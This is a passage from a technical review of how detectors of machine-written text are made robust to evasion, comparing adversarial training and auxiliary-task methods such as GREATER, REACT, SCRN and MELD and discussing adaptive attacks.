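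These experiments show that the training carried over to a stronger paraphraser, but that is still the same kind of attack. RADAR's AUROC ranged from 0.955 on paraphrased news to 0.763 on paraphrased essays by non-native speakers. A respectable AUROC also did not guarantee a useful catch rate, as Shill and Nandi later reported a rate of 24% at a 1% false positive rate.

RADAR lost about five points of AUROC on unaltered text, which Hu and colleagues attribute to a trade-off with robustness. Tuning may explain some of that loss. In a test with the language model Vicuna-7B, raising λ from 0.5 to 0.6 improved AUROC from 0.906 to 0.937 on unaltered text and from 0.892 to 0.920 on text from the unseen paraphraser. But Hu and colleagues compared ten values of λ on the same datasets they used for evaluation, so the scores for the best value are probably slightly inflated.

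### GREATER: an attacker that gets harder to beat

RADAR's attacker only paraphrases. Li, Zhang and colleagues wanted a detector that would also withstand attacks of other kinds, and they built a training system called GREATER. Its attacker makes small word-level changes to machine texts and can see the detector's output but not its parameters. For a batch of M texts, the detector's loss is

(1/M) × Σ [−log P(cᵢ | xᵢ) − log P(cᵢ | x̃ᵢ)]

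Here xᵢ is the original text, x̃ᵢ is the attacked version and cᵢ is the correct label, which the attack does not change. The first term penalises mistakes on the original and the second penalises mistakes on the attacked version, with equal weight. A detector can't make this loss small by learning only to spot the attack, because it would then fail on the originals.

In each training step, the attacker updates first, while the detector stays frozen, and produces new attacked texts. The detector then trains on these texts and the originals. The attacker is fairly weak early in training, so the detector trains on easy cases before hard ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that this progression helps the defence work against other attacks. This is plausible because a detector learns little from texts it can't yet tell from human writing early in training, or from easy texts near the end.

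They tested the idea by training one version of GREATER on fixed attacked texts and another with the updating attacker. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) under paraphrasing, which neither version was trained on.

| Passes through the training data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacked texts | 59.04% | 52.17% | 45.52% | 40.17% | 34.52% | 34.08% |
| Updating attacker | 57.64% | 46.08% | 21.85% | 10.28% | 4.77% | 3.45% |

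The two versions performed almost equally at first. The one trained on fixed texts had nearly stopped improving by the fifth pass, as one would expect if it had little left to learn from them. Meanwhile, the attacker's success rate against a separate, undefended detector rose from 77% after the first pass to 97% after the sixth. This comparison is the best direct evidence that updating the attacker during training helps, because the rest of the system stayed the same.

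Li, Zhang and colleagues also varied how many times the attacker could query the detector for each text during training. Raising this limit from the lowest setting to the highest cut the attack success rate (ASR) under paraphrasing from 10.80% to 3.45%.

### How GREATER compares with fixed augmentation

The main comparison covers ten rival defences. Nearly all of them, like GREATER, started from XLM-RoBERTa-base and trained on 8,000 texts, with attacks on 20% of the machine-written ones. The "text perturbations" in the table are eleven tests in which the attacker does not consult the detector. They include paraphrasing and "mixed edits", which combine look-alike letters, invisible characters and changes of capitalisation. In the six query-based attacks, the attacker uses feedback from the detector. All figures are ASRs, so lower is better.

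| Defence | Paraphrasing | Mixed edits | Average, text perturbations | Average, query-based attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.58% | 34.65% | 33.75% | 66.20% |
| Augmentation with edits | 54.65% | 4.58% | 26.42% | 57.87% |
| Augmentation with paraphrases | 6.27% | 32.33% | 24.41% | 57.05% |
| CERT-ED | 32.10% | 16.74% | 14.66% | 17.52% |
| RADAR | 2.08% | 18.76% | 17.07% | 21.26% |
| OUTFOX | 14.96% | 11.33% | 6.20% | not tested |
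| GREATER | 3.45% | 8.85% | 1.78% | 12.42% |

CERT-ED trains on texts with randomly deleted words. OUTFOX gives a large language model examples of attacked texts and has it classify new ones.

Augmentation worked very well against the attack used in training and poorly against the other. Training on edits cut the ASR for edits from about 35% to under 5% but left more than half of the paraphrases undetected. Training on paraphrases did the reverse. Augmentation even raised the ASR of an attack that interferes with the text while the language model is generating it, from 32% with no defence to 47% after training on edits and 44% after training on paraphrases.

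Augmentation with edits had a lower ASR than GREATER on edits, and RADAR had a lower ASR on paraphrases. But GREATER came close to the specialist in both cases without having trained on either attack, as the argument for surviving traces predicts. Teja and colleagues have since measured the limits of standard adversarial training, so this transfer cannot be taken for granted.

GREATER's average ASR of 1.78% makes it look somewhat better than it is, because two of the eleven text perturbations barely worked on the undefended detector either, with ASRs of 1.40% and zero. Normalisation should also deal with much of the mixed-edit attack with almost no extra work. More importantly, ASR covers only machine texts, so a detector that flagged everything would have an ASR of zero. The comparison doesn't include the rate at which human texts were wrongly flagged.

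The query-based average combines very different success rates. Five of the six attacks succeeded between 5% and 6.2% of the time. The sixth, GREATER's own attacker, which the training was built around, succeeded 46.08% of the time, down from 96.58% against the undefended detector. It also needed about 191 queries per text, up from 63, but an attacker willing to make the extra queries would still get nearly half of the texts through.

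The paper's headline result is that GREATER lowers the average ASR to 5.53%, 0.67 points below the 6.20% of OUTFOX, the best earlier defence. But the two averages cover different attacks. OUTFOX was tested on only the eleven text perturbations, because its detector is a closed commercial model, while GREATER's average also includes the six query-based attacks, which are much harder. On the eleven perturbations alone, GREATER's lead is 4.42 points. CERT-ED, the best rival tested on all the attacks, averaged 15.67%, about ten points worse than GREATER.

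Label smoothing may also have helped GREATER. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained its detector with this technique, which discourages overconfidence by setting the target probability for the right label a little below 1. They don't report how much of the improvement comes from it.

The benefit also depends on the underlying network. In a further test under paraphrasing, GREATER cut the ASR of XLM-RoBERTa-large from 82% to under 2% and that of RoBERTa-base from 82% to 15%. For ALBERT-base, which has only 12 million parameters, the ASR fell from 64% to 36%, and for the larger ALBERT, with 18 million, it fell from 97% to 43%. Very small networks may have too little capacity to learn the subtler traces, although ALBERT also differs from the others in design.

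### REACT: training with few labelled texts

GREATER needed thousands of labelled texts, but a developer facing a new language model or an unusual kind of writing may have only a few dozen. *Fight Poison with Poison* describes REACT, a system for this situation. Its attacker is a small language model that rewrites training texts to sound more human, guided by examples from a pool that grows during training. The detector, RoBERTa-base, trains normally for three passes through the data and then against the attacker for three more.

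The detector's loss has three parts. The first is the usual penalty on the original text. The second is the penalty for failing to label the rewrite as machine-written, at half weight, so that the stream of new machine texts does not swamp the few originals. The third acts on the lists of numbers that the encoder produces for the original and the rewrite. It uses their cosine similarity c, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated:

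- If the original is also machine-written, the penalty is max(0, 0.9 − c), which pulls the two lists together.
- If the original is human, the penalty is max(0, c − 0.3), which pushes them apart.

This contrastive penalty lets the detector learn from every pair, which is useful when there are few pairs. The second case also teaches REACT to treat an AI rewrite of a person's own text as machine-written. People who use AI to polish their prose might reasonably object to that classification.

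The experiments used four datasets, including RAID. Training used 32, 64, 128 or 256 labelled texts, with three random samples of each size, and each test set had 1,000 human and 1,000 machine texts. REACT's average F1 was 93.72, while the best of eight rivals, a version of GREATER trained on the same few texts, reached 88.77. Across four kinds of attack, REACT's average ASR was 10.04%, on average 3.66 points below the best rival in each setting. REACT trains on one of these kinds of attack, in which a language model rewrites text to sound more human, though a different model did the rewriting in the tests.

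At 1% FPR, REACT caught 80.81% of unattacked machine texts on average, compared with 76.29% for GREATER and 68.07% for Fast-DetectGPT, a zero-shot detector. REACT's average includes some poor results. With 32 training texts from RAID, it caught only 33%, with a standard deviation of 27 points between samples, while Fast-DetectGPT caught 70%. REACT needed 128 texts to overtake Fast-DetectGPT on RAID, and reached 83% with 256. A developer with only a few dozen varied examples may therefore be better off with a zero-shot detector, at least for unattacked text.

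REACT also did well on data unlike its training set. After training on student essays and their machine-written counterparts from the OUTFOX dataset, it was 86.6% accurate on HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers. The other five trained detectors averaged between 35% and 53%, no better than guessing.

The most instructive result comes from taking parts of REACT away. Without the contrastive penalty, its average ASR doubled to 20.84%. Without the retrieved examples, which make the attacker's rewrites more convincing, it rose to 23.53%. The damage was worst on RAID:

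| Training, RAID | ASR, 128 labelled texts | ASR, 256 labelled texts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.41% | 28.51% |
| Adversarial training, weaker attacker | 61.78% | 61.65% |
| Adversarial training, full REACT | 16.97% | 20.07% |

Training against the stronger attacker made the detector much harder to fool, but training against the weaker one left it much easier to fool than no adversarial training. This fits the argument for the defence, which specifies strong attacks. A plausible explanation is that the weaker rewrites shared some obvious feature that the detector learned to look for and that other attacks lacked.

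### TASTE: languages absent from training

Most of this work uses English. *Learning from Dictionary* (Li, Zhou and Xie, 2026) extends the approach to languages in which a developer has no labelled texts. In its system, TASTE, the attacker uses translation dictionaries to mix words from other languages into machine texts. The detector learns to classify these mixed texts, and the attacker and detector update together, as in GREATER.

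This creates a shortcut, since the detector could learn that a foreign word in an English sentence means "machine". TASTE therefore adds a loss that encourages the encoder to leave out information about language. An unsigned online summary of the paper describes how this works. A small extra network predicts from the encoder's output whether a text contains foreign words. Training corrects that network as usual but reverses the corrections when they reach the encoder, so the encoder changes in ways that make the prediction harder.

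Li, Zhou and Xie tested TASTE on nine languages and eight kinds of attack. According to the online summary, its average F1 was 0.773, compared with 0.709 for the best of eight other detectors, and its average ASR was 18.0%, compared with 21.8% for the runner-up, GREATER.

The same summary reports a much smaller gain on languages absent from training, where the method should matter most. The labelled texts were all in English, and the dictionaries covered Arabic, Chinese, German and Russian. On the four languages in neither, Bulgarian, Indonesian, Italian and Urdu, TASTE's F1 was 0.786, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary fine-tuned multilingual network. If these second-hand figures are right, most of the average improvement came from languages in the labelled texts or the dictionaries.

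Training against a stronger attacker is not always better. TASTE did best when the attacker replaced about 5% of the words. At 25%, the attack success rate rose from 18.0% to 34.2% and accuracy fell from 76.2% to 73.1%, probably because such heavily altered texts no longer resembled the test texts.

### The computing cost

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to produce new texts throughout. GREATER's attacker also has to query the detector repeatedly for each text. If half of its 8,000 training texts were machine-written, and 20% of those were attacked in each of six passes, there would be 4,800 attacks. At 100 queries each, the detector would have to score 480,000 texts for the attacks, ten times as many as the 48,000 it processes in ordinary training.

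Li, Zhang and colleagues used four Nvidia A100 data-centre GPUs and listed the substantial cost as a limitation. Hu and colleagues ran RADAR on two older V100s, and REACT ran on two RTX 4090 consumer graphics cards. According to the online summary of TASTE, a training step took 150 seconds with no word replacement and 9,468 seconds (more than two and a half hours) when the attacker replaced 30% of the words.

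Adversarial training requires extra computation only during training. The developer can then discard the attacker, and the remaining detector is no larger or slower than one with ordinary fine-tuning. The members of an ensemble may need no special training, but several of them usually have to run on every text. For a service that checks millions of documents, adversarial training could easily require less computation overall, as long as new language models and new attacks do not force the developer to repeat it too often.

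## The case for adding auxiliary tasks

A detector trained only on the labels "human" and "machine" learns whatever separates the two sets of training texts, which may have little to do with how people and machines write. For example, *MELD* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) paired passages from scientific papers with AI rewrites of them. The human passages came from source files whose lines had often been broken by hand, while most of the rewrites had no line breaks. The density of line breaks alone distinguished the human version from the rewrite in 93% of the pairs. A detector could have done very well on this data without learning anything about prose, and then failed as soon as someone re-wrapped the lines.

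People who favour auxiliary tasks argue that a detector trained only on yes-or-no labels can rely too much on shortcuts such as line breaks. These may separate human passages from rewrites, but they are little help in telling GPT's prose from Llama's, or a polished paragraph from a summarised one. To make those predictions too, the encoder has to learn finer features of the writing. Supporters hope that most of these features will remain when an attacker swaps some words or adds some typos. Adversarial training serves the same goal by using harder texts. With auxiliary tasks, developers can keep the same texts and train the detector to predict more about each one.

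### One encoder and several heads

A multi-task detector has one encoder and several heads, which are small networks that each make one prediction from the encoder's output. One of the simplest auxiliary tasks is naming the language of the text. The UPB team, from Bucharest, used it in their 2023 entry to a contest with English and Spanish texts, which scored detectors on ordinary accuracy and not under attack. The loss for a detector of this kind is a weighted sum:

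L = L_detection + λ L_language

Suppose a text is machine-written Spanish, and the detector gives "machine" a probability of 0.7 and "Spanish" a probability of 0.5. The two penalties are −log 0.7 = 0.36 and −log 0.5 = 0.69. If λ is 0.2, the total is 0.36 + 0.2 × 0.69 = 0.50. Each head learns only from its own penalty, but the encoder learns from both, with the language penalty weighted at one fifth. Over many texts, the encoder learns features that help with both predictions.

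Identifying the language is probably too easy a task to help much. Once the network gives the right language a probability of 0.999, the penalty is only 0.001 and the task hardly changes the encoder. A useful auxiliary task has to stay difficult for a while and depend on features that also matter for detection. The weight λ must also be chosen carefully, since a large value can make the encoder better at the auxiliary task but worse at detection.

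Extra heads take almost no computation to run, and a developer who only wants a verdict can discard them after training. In MELD, the parts on top of the encoder have 87,134 parameters in total, less than 0.01% as many as the encoder. The main difficulty is getting labels, because somebody has to know which generator, domain or type of rewriting each training text belongs to.

Some detectors use extra knowledge without adding a task. J-Guard, a 2023 detector for machine-written news, takes stylistic cues drawn from journalism as input features alongside the text. The detector doesn't have to predict these cues, so they don't train the encoder the way a second head does. An attacker who changes the cues also changes the detector's input directly.

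### Predicting the domain or the generator

*Advacheck at GenAI Detection Task 1* (Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known success for a domain task, a system that won the English section of the GenAI Detection Task 1 contest. The training set had more than 600,000 texts from dozens of domains and generators. In such a large mixture, many features separate the two labels by accident. Gritsai and colleagues reasoned that these accidental features differ between tasks, so a feature that helps with several tasks at once is less likely to be accidental.

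Gritsai and colleagues used a DeBERTa encoder with three heads. One predicted whether a text was written by a human or a machine. The other two predicted a text's source within two of the collections that made up the training set, one choosing among five sources in HC3 and the other among six in M4GT. The team first trained the heads with the encoder frozen, then trained everything together, and used only the human-or-machine head for the final verdict.

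On the test set, this detector reached a macro F1 of 0.816, compared with 0.785 for the same encoder trained on detection alone. Raising its threshold to 0.92 increased the score to 0.831 and put it in first place, less than 0.001 ahead of the runner-up. The published comparison gives no adjusted threshold for the single-task detector, so the fair estimate of the gain from the extra tasks is the three-point difference before the adjustment.

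Adding more tasks did not always improve the detector. Macro F1 was 0.827 with only the HC3 head added and 0.811 with only the M4GT head. Adding a third domain head, for another collection, cut the score to 0.792, removing nearly all of the gain. This drop did not show up on the development set, where the three-head version scored 0.914 and the winning combination only 0.880. A developer can't assume that a plausible task will help, or that validation scores will show when it doesn't.

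Gritsai and colleagues measured ordinary F1 and did not test the system under attack. Their error analysis is a little discouraging about its robustness, because the mistakes were concentrated in two collections whose creators had rewritten, edited or "humanised" some of the texts. The detector made far fewer mistakes on raw output from language models.

Ta, Van and colleagues (2025), in *FAID*, use the generator instead of the domain. They treat each family of language models, such as GPT or Gemini, as an author with a style of its own. A contrastive penalty like REACT's pulls together texts by the same author and pushes apart texts by different authors. For a given text, let s⁺ be its average similarity to texts that should be close, and let sₖ be its similarity to each text k that should be distant. The penalty is

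−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sₖ/τ)) ]

where τ controls how sharply the penalty reacts to differences. With τ at 0.7, s⁺ at 0.9 and a single distant text at 0.2, the penalty is 0.31. If the distant text's similarity rises to 0.8, the penalty doubles to 0.62. FAID applies this at several levels, so that two GPT texts should end up closer than a GPT text and a Llama text, which in turn should be closer than either is to human writing. It adds the result to the ordinary detection loss.

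The detector classifies texts as human, machine or a mixture of both. On generators absent from training, FAID was 93.3% accurate, against 86.0% for the best of three rivals. On a new domain, English-language test essays, it reached 62.8% against 55.6%. These margins are respectable, but the generator task may explain only part of them. FAID's trained classifier did 15% to 30% worse on unseen data when used directly, so Ta and colleagues replaced it with a search for the most similar texts in a database. On new generators, the search method they chose gave 93.3% and the worst alternative 80.2%. The choice of encoder mattered as much. In their comparison of encoders, ordinary RoBERTa reached 73.5% and the multilingual model they picked reached 87.5%, already ahead of the best rival system.

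Ta and colleagues did not test FAID with only the contrastive penalty removed, so the penalty's own contribution is unknown. They did not test attacks either. Their closest test used 400 texts that five annotators had revised by correcting spelling and replacing words. FAID was 84.8% accurate on these texts, but the annotators were trying to improve the writing, and an attacker would choose different changes.

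### Making the domain unpredictable

Advacheck's extra heads make the encoder keep information about a text's domain, whereas domain-adversarial training makes it discard that information. If most of the recipes in a training set are machine-written and most of the reviews are human-written, a detector can classify many texts correctly by treating cooking words as a sign of machine writing. It can't use that shortcut if the encoder's output no longer reveals whether a text is a recipe or a review.

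The method attaches a domain head to the encoder and reverses the corrections that flow back from it, as TASTE does to hide which languages a text contains. The component that does this is called a gradient reversal layer. With η for the size of each training step and α for the weight of the domain task, the updates are

domain head: θ_d ← θ_d − η ∂L_domain/∂θ_d

encoder: θ_e ← θ_e − η (∂L_detection/∂θ_e − α ∂L_domain/∂θ_e)

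The minus sign before α is the reversal. With an ordinary domain head, there would be a plus sign in its place.

Gradient reversal can move a parameter in the opposite direction from an ordinary domain head. Suppose that raising a parameter slightly would cut the detection loss by 3 units and the domain loss by 10. With an ordinary head at a weight of 0.2, the combined benefit is 3 + 2 = 5, so training raises the parameter. With gradient reversal at the same weight, the benefit is only 3 − 2 = 1. At a weight of 0.5, it is 3 − 5 = −2, so training lowers the parameter even though detection gets worse. Hiding the domain can therefore destroy useful evidence, especially when the domain and the label are closely linked in the training data.

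People recommend both learning the domain and forgetting it, and both recommendations could be right. Knowing the domain helps when the same feature means different things in different places. For example, very even sentences may be normal in a legal document but suspicious in a Reddit post. Forgetting the domain helps when the training set contains too many machine-written recipes. Which problem is worse depends on the data, and neither the work by Gritsai and colleagues nor the domain-adversarial entry discussed next includes a comparison of the two.

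That entry comes from Agrahari, Mishra and Kumar (2025), in *Random at GenAI Detection Task 3*, who competed in a contest on attacked texts from RAID. Their encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, feeds a detection head, a domain head behind a gradient reversal layer, and an ordinary head that names the type of attack. The loss is

L = L_detection + α L_domain + γ L_attack

The system performed poorly under attack. The published scores range from 0.245 to 0.440 on an unnamed measure, and they cover the conditions in which it did best, namely Wikipedia texts with invisible characters or look-alike letters. Agrahari and colleagues acknowledge that the system still fails to generalise.

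This is weak evidence about gradient reversal itself, because there is no version without the domain head to compare with. The description of the training data also suggests another possible cause. The inputs included the text, its domain, its attack type and the name of its generator. The generator field had twelve values although the contest covered eleven language models, so the twelfth was presumably "human". A detector could have read the right answer from that field in training, but the test texts came without this extra information.

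### Reconstructing a noisy text and agreeing with itself

Other auxiliary tasks need no additional labels. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are AI-Generated Text Detectors Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, built a detector called SCRN (Siamese Calibrated Reconstruction Network) that learns to undo random damage to its own view of a text:

1. RoBERTa turns each token into a list of 768 numbers, and a small network compresses this to 512.
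2. The detector adds random noise to the compressed numbers. A learned value for each token sets the amount.
3. Another small network tries to rebuild the original 768 numbers from the noisy ones. The reconstruction penalty is the average squared error.
4. The detection head works from the rebuilt numbers.

Without a constraint, training would shrink the noise to nothing, because that makes reconstruction easy. Huang and colleagues prevent this by adding a penalty, p² − 2 log |p|, where p is the noise scale. The penalty grows as |p| becomes large or approaches zero, and it is lowest when |p| is 1, where its derivative, 2p − 2/p, is zero.

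An attacker's changes aren't random, however, and Huang and colleagues found that reconstruction alone left the detector vulnerable. They therefore run each training text through the noisy part twice, with independent noise, and penalise any difference between the two predictions. This penalty, the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, responds to differences that barely affect the usual classification loss. If the two copies of a machine text get probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999, both predictions are right and their classification losses add up to only 0.010, but the disagreement penalty is 0.023. To reduce it, the detector has to use features that survive the noise equally well each time.

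The full loss weights the classification penalties of the two copies by 0.5, their reconstruction penalties by 0.01 and the disagreement between the copies by 0.5. After training, the detector needs only one noisy copy, and it keeps 92.7% of RoBERTa's speed when scoring texts one at a time.

These tasks have been properly tested under attack, unlike the domain and generator tasks. The table shows the share of machine texts that each detector still caught after an attacker, guided by the detector's output, replaced words with synonyms. RMLM is a detector trained on attacked texts. All the detectors were trained on HC3 for the first three rows, and on texts from the same five generators that supplied the test for the last row.

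| Test texts | Plain RoBERTa | RMLM | SCRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 | 38.5% | 73.5% | 94.5% |
| Answers from another collection | 6.5% | 5.5% | 40.5% |
| News, essays and stories | 0% | 9.5% | 71.0% |
| Five generators | 64.5% | 69.0% | 87.0% |

RMLM's training on attacked text helped a lot on HC3 but hardly at all on the other two collections it had not seen. SCRN kept much more of its advantage on those two. Some of the gap between RMLM and SCRN may be due to RMLM's different encoder, BERT, but SCRN also did far better in every row than plain RoBERTa, which uses the same encoder as SCRN.

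The 71% for news, essays and stories makes SCRN look better than it is. SCRN also wrongly flagged 29.5% of unattacked human texts in that test, compared with 17% for plain RoBERTa, so part of its success came from labelling more texts as machine-written. The test with five generators is more reassuring because Huang and colleagues repeated it with the threshold set for a 1% FPR. At that threshold, the attack reduced the share of machine texts caught from 91% to 62% for plain RoBERTa and from 89% to 81% for SCRN.

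Each of these figures comes from 200 machine texts, and the protection was weaker against some other attacks. On the second collection of answers, SCRN caught 17% of texts after an attack that made small edits and 31% after one that imitated typing errors. A rival that combines its predictions for many partly masked copies of a text caught 36% after the typing-error attack. Huang and colleagues did not test paraphrasing because they considered a paraphrase a completely modified text rather than a small disturbance.

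They attacked the system's parts separately, so their results are the most direct evidence that auxiliary tasks can add robustness. Each accuracy below is the average of the results for word-swap attacks on machine texts and on human texts, so a detector that resisted every attack on human text but none on machine text would score 50%.

| Version | HC3 | Other answers | News, essays, stories | Five generators |
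|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither task | 69.0% | 40.3% | 29.5% | 63.5% |
| Reconstruction only | 50.0% | 42.5% | 41.8% | 87.5% |
| Agreement only | 79.3% | 36.8% | 35.0% | 68.0% |
| Both tasks | 97.3% | 70.0% | 62.8% | 89.3% |

On the first three test sets, neither task helped much alone, and each made results worse on one of them. Together they added between 28 and 33 points. A likely reason is that noise without agreement makes the verdicts erratic, which helps an attacker who can keep querying until one is wrong, while training for agreement without realistic noise gives the detector too little variation to learn from. The last column doesn't fit this explanation, because reconstruction alone produced nearly all of the gain there.

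### MELD: many tasks and a cleaning step

MELD, short for Multi-Task Equilibrated Learning Detector, combines predictions about the generator with a task that discourages sensitivity to formatting. Its encoder has about a billion parameters and maps each token to a point in a 48-dimensional space. Eight learned points in this space represent human writing, so that different human styles can each have one nearby. The space also has one point for each of seven generator families: GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and a mixed group.

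Roughly, a token's score for a family is its squared distance from the nearest human point minus its squared distance from that family's point. If the squared distances are 4 and 1, the score is 3 and the token looks machine-written. The document's score is the average of the highest-scoring quarter of its tokens, which keeps the human tokens in a long text from outweighing a short machine-written passage.

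The training loss has four parts:

L = L_family + 0.15 L_rewrite + 0.15 L_generator + 0.10 L_format

- L_family is the detection loss. It consists of seven separate human-or-machine tests, one for each family, and all seven count equally.
- L_rewrite is the penalty for misjudging what the language model did: generate a text, polish it, paraphrase it, "humanise" it, summarise it or expand it.
- L_generator is the penalty for naming the wrong family.
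- L_format applies to 15% of the training examples. It compares the scores of two randomly reformatted copies of the same text and penalises the difference.

The equal weighting in L_family addresses a weakness of the single label. MELD's raw training data contains 39 GPT texts for every Claude text. A detector that caught every GPT text and missed every Claude text would classify 97.5% of these texts correctly, and training with an ordinary loss would do little to improve it. Its accuracy averaged by family would be only 50%.

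MELD also normalises every text before scoring it, with a cleaning step that is fixed rather than learned and that collapses extra white space. After cleaning, a copy with different formatting becomes the same string as the original, so it gets the same score however sensitive the network is. Li, Wan and colleagues checked 484,396 combinations of formatting changes and found no exception.

The design offers a much looser guarantee against changes in wording. MELD limits each token's score for a family to between −30 and 30. In a text of 400 tokens, the document score averages the top 100, so changing ten token scores can move it by at most 2 × 30 × 10 / 100 = 6. A shift of 6 is still large, given that the median human text in the calibration set scored −5.5. The limit also applies to token scores, not words. The encoder interprets each token in context, so one new word can change the scores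 of many neighbours.

### How MELD performed under attack

On the RAID leaderboard in September 2026, MELD ranked first among detectors with a paper and a public model or code. These are catch rates at 1% FPR:

| Detector | Unattacked texts only | All texts, including attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MELD | 99.40% | 99.24% |
| Grammarly | 99.69% | 98.21% |
| GPTZero | 95.72% | 92.93% |
| ModernBERT-Detect | 98.18% | 88.23% |

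MELD lost almost nothing when the RAID test included attacks, while ModernBERT-Detect, the next-best open detector, lost ten points. But MELD's training data included RAID's own training texts, so the generators and domains were familiar, and the attacks probably were too. Its high score shows that MELD can learn RAID thoroughly, but not how well it handles new generators, domains or attacks.

Li, Wan and colleagues therefore built a second test, MELD-eval, using four newer chat models that had supplied no training texts: OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini, Google's Gemini-3-Flash, Anthropic's Claude-Haiku-4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen-3.6-Plus. It reuses RAID's domains and six of its attack types. At 1% FPR, MELD caught 99.7% of the machine texts and ModernBERT-Detect caught 95.5%. The other eight detectors each caught less than 35%, including Binoculars at 0.6% and RADAR at 1.3%.

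MELD had trained on text from older models in all four of the new models' families. DeepSeek is a stricter test because its family was absent from training. MELD caught 98.0% of the texts from one DeepSeek model and 98.3% from another, again at 1% FPR. It classed most of them as GPT and most of the rest as Qwen, which suggests that a new family can resemble old ones closely enough to be detected. The DeepSeek texts were rewrites of scientific passages, produced with the same instructions as much of the training data, so only the generator was new. None of the six attacks in MELD-eval was a paraphrase.

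MELD did worse on some other collections. Its AUROC was 0.82 on machine texts that human experts had edited, 0.80 on a collection of texts from 2019-era models and 0.78 on M4GT. Unfamiliar material is unlikely to explain the M4GT score, since the training data included other texts from M4GT. ModernBERT-Detect scored 0.77 on M4GT, a difference within the margin of error.

Li, Wan and colleagues used 400 pairs of scientific passages to test whether a detector's score depends more on who wrote the text or on its formatting. They turned normalisation off and put each passage into eight formats, including headings, bullet lists, tables and code blocks. Replacing a human passage with an AI rewrite of the same content typically moved MELD's score by 10.27, while reformatting moved it by 0.32, about a thirtieth as much. For ModernBERT-Detect the figures were 1.64 and 1.87, so formatting affected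 its score more than authorship did.

In the worst of the eight formats, ModernBERT-Detect wrongly flagged 7.7% of human passages at a threshold meant to flag 1%, while MELD flagged 1.8%. With normalisation back on, all four detectors tested, including three that had never trained on L_format, flagged between 0.8% and 1.0%. A developer worried only about formatting could get the same protection by normalising the text first, without retraining the detector.

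### Did the tasks or the data do the work?

MELD differs from other detectors in much more than its auxiliary tasks. It has a large encoder and 10.3 million training examples, including 1.25 million pairs of human scientific passages and AI rewrites. These pairs are another way to discourage shortcuts. If a human passage about quantum optics and its AI rewrite both appear in training with opposite labels, the classifier can't use the topic to tell them apart. It can't use the equations or citations either, because the rewrites preserve them exactly.

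To separate these influences, Li, Wan and colleagues retrained MELD with one component removed at a time and tested each version on the same 12,000 validation texts.

| Version | Caught at 1% FPR | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Full MELD | 98.25% | 1.75% |
| No rewrite-task prediction | 97.45% | 2.55% |
| No format consistency | 96.84% | 3.16% |
| Half of the pairs removed | 96.71% | 3.29% |
| No generator prediction | 96.10% | 3.90% |
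| One text removed from every pair | 94.62% | 5.38% |

Every removal made MELD worse, and the differences are larger than they look in the middle column. Without generator prediction, MELD missed more than twice as many machine texts. This probably understates the value of generator labels, because that version still had the seven family tests, which use the same labels.

Breaking up the pairs did the most damage and tripled the number of misses. Some of this came from having less data, since removing one text from every pair shrinks the training set by about 12%. Removing half of the pairs whole shrinks it by the same amount but leaves the remaining pairs intact. The classifier trained that way caught 96.71%, so losing data lowered the detection rate by about 1.5 points and losing the matching lowered it by another 2.1. Generator prediction added 2.15 points in the same experiment, about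 as much as matching and clearly more than rewrite-task prediction, which added 0.8.

Li, Wan and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Adding up the three tasks' contributions also doesn't give their joint value. The sum could be very misleading, since in SCRN two tasks that were nearly useless apart worked very well together. Estimating the joint value would require a version of MELD with all of the matched pairs but no auxiliary tasks, which the ablations don't include.

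The ablations tested the format task on 186 documents. With normalisation off, the full detector wrongly flagged three documents in the worst format (an FPR of 1.61%), while the version without the format task flagged sixteen (8.60%). With normalisation on, every version wrongly flagged just one. The format task clearly worked, but normalisation removes most of the need for it. Its remaining benefit is the 1.4-point gain in ordinary detection shown in the table, perhaps because a network that cannot rely on layout has to learn more from the prose.

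All of these comparisons use validation texts from the same mixture of sources as the training data, so they explain MELD's accuracy on familiar material better than its results on DeepSeek or its resistance to attack. It is quite possible that generator prediction matters more on new generators than on old ones, or that the matched pairs account for most of the robustness to rewording, but Li, Wan and colleagues did not test the reduced versions on DeepSeek or under attack.

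## The case that a determined attacker defeats all three

Most results so far come from tests in which attackers altered text without studying the defence. Sceptics argue that such tests make a defence look stronger than it is, because a determined attacker will look for whatever it misses. They also argue, on mathematical grounds, that if machine text becomes similar enough to human text, even a perfectly built detector cannot reliably separate the two.

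### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

An adaptive attacker is a realistic opponent for a fake-text classifier. As Fortune (2025) points out, detectors have to be publicly available to be useful, which also helps people who want to evade them. A student can often run an essay through the school's detector before handing it in.

Image-recognition researchers had earlier found that tiny changes to an image's pixels could make a neural network misclassify it. They proposed many defences, most of which failed under serious attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that almost no new defences faced adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They then bypassed all thirteen defences they selected from leading conferences, including ensembles.

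Nearly all thirteen defences had already faced attacks that their developers called adaptive, but the developers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, without adjusting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing cannot be automated, because each defence needs an attack designed for it. Developers should therefore assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and should try as hard to break it as they tried to build it.

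By this standard, there is little evidence for text ensembles. None of the ensembles described earlier was tested against an attacker trying to fool the whole ensemble. Some single detectors have faced harder tests, and GREATER's attacker still got nearly half its texts past the detector trained against it.

### Three combined defences that failed

The best-known test of whether weak defences become strong in combination comes from He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. They attacked three combinations that protect image classifiers:

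- **Feature squeezing** runs the classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. If the predictions differ too much, it rejects the image.
- **Specialists+1** has one classifier that chooses among all the labels and a group of specialists that each choose among some of them. Low agreement suggests an attack.
- **Three separate detectors** look for signs of tampering in different ways. Their developers had not designed them to work together, and the combination rejects an image if any one of them objects.

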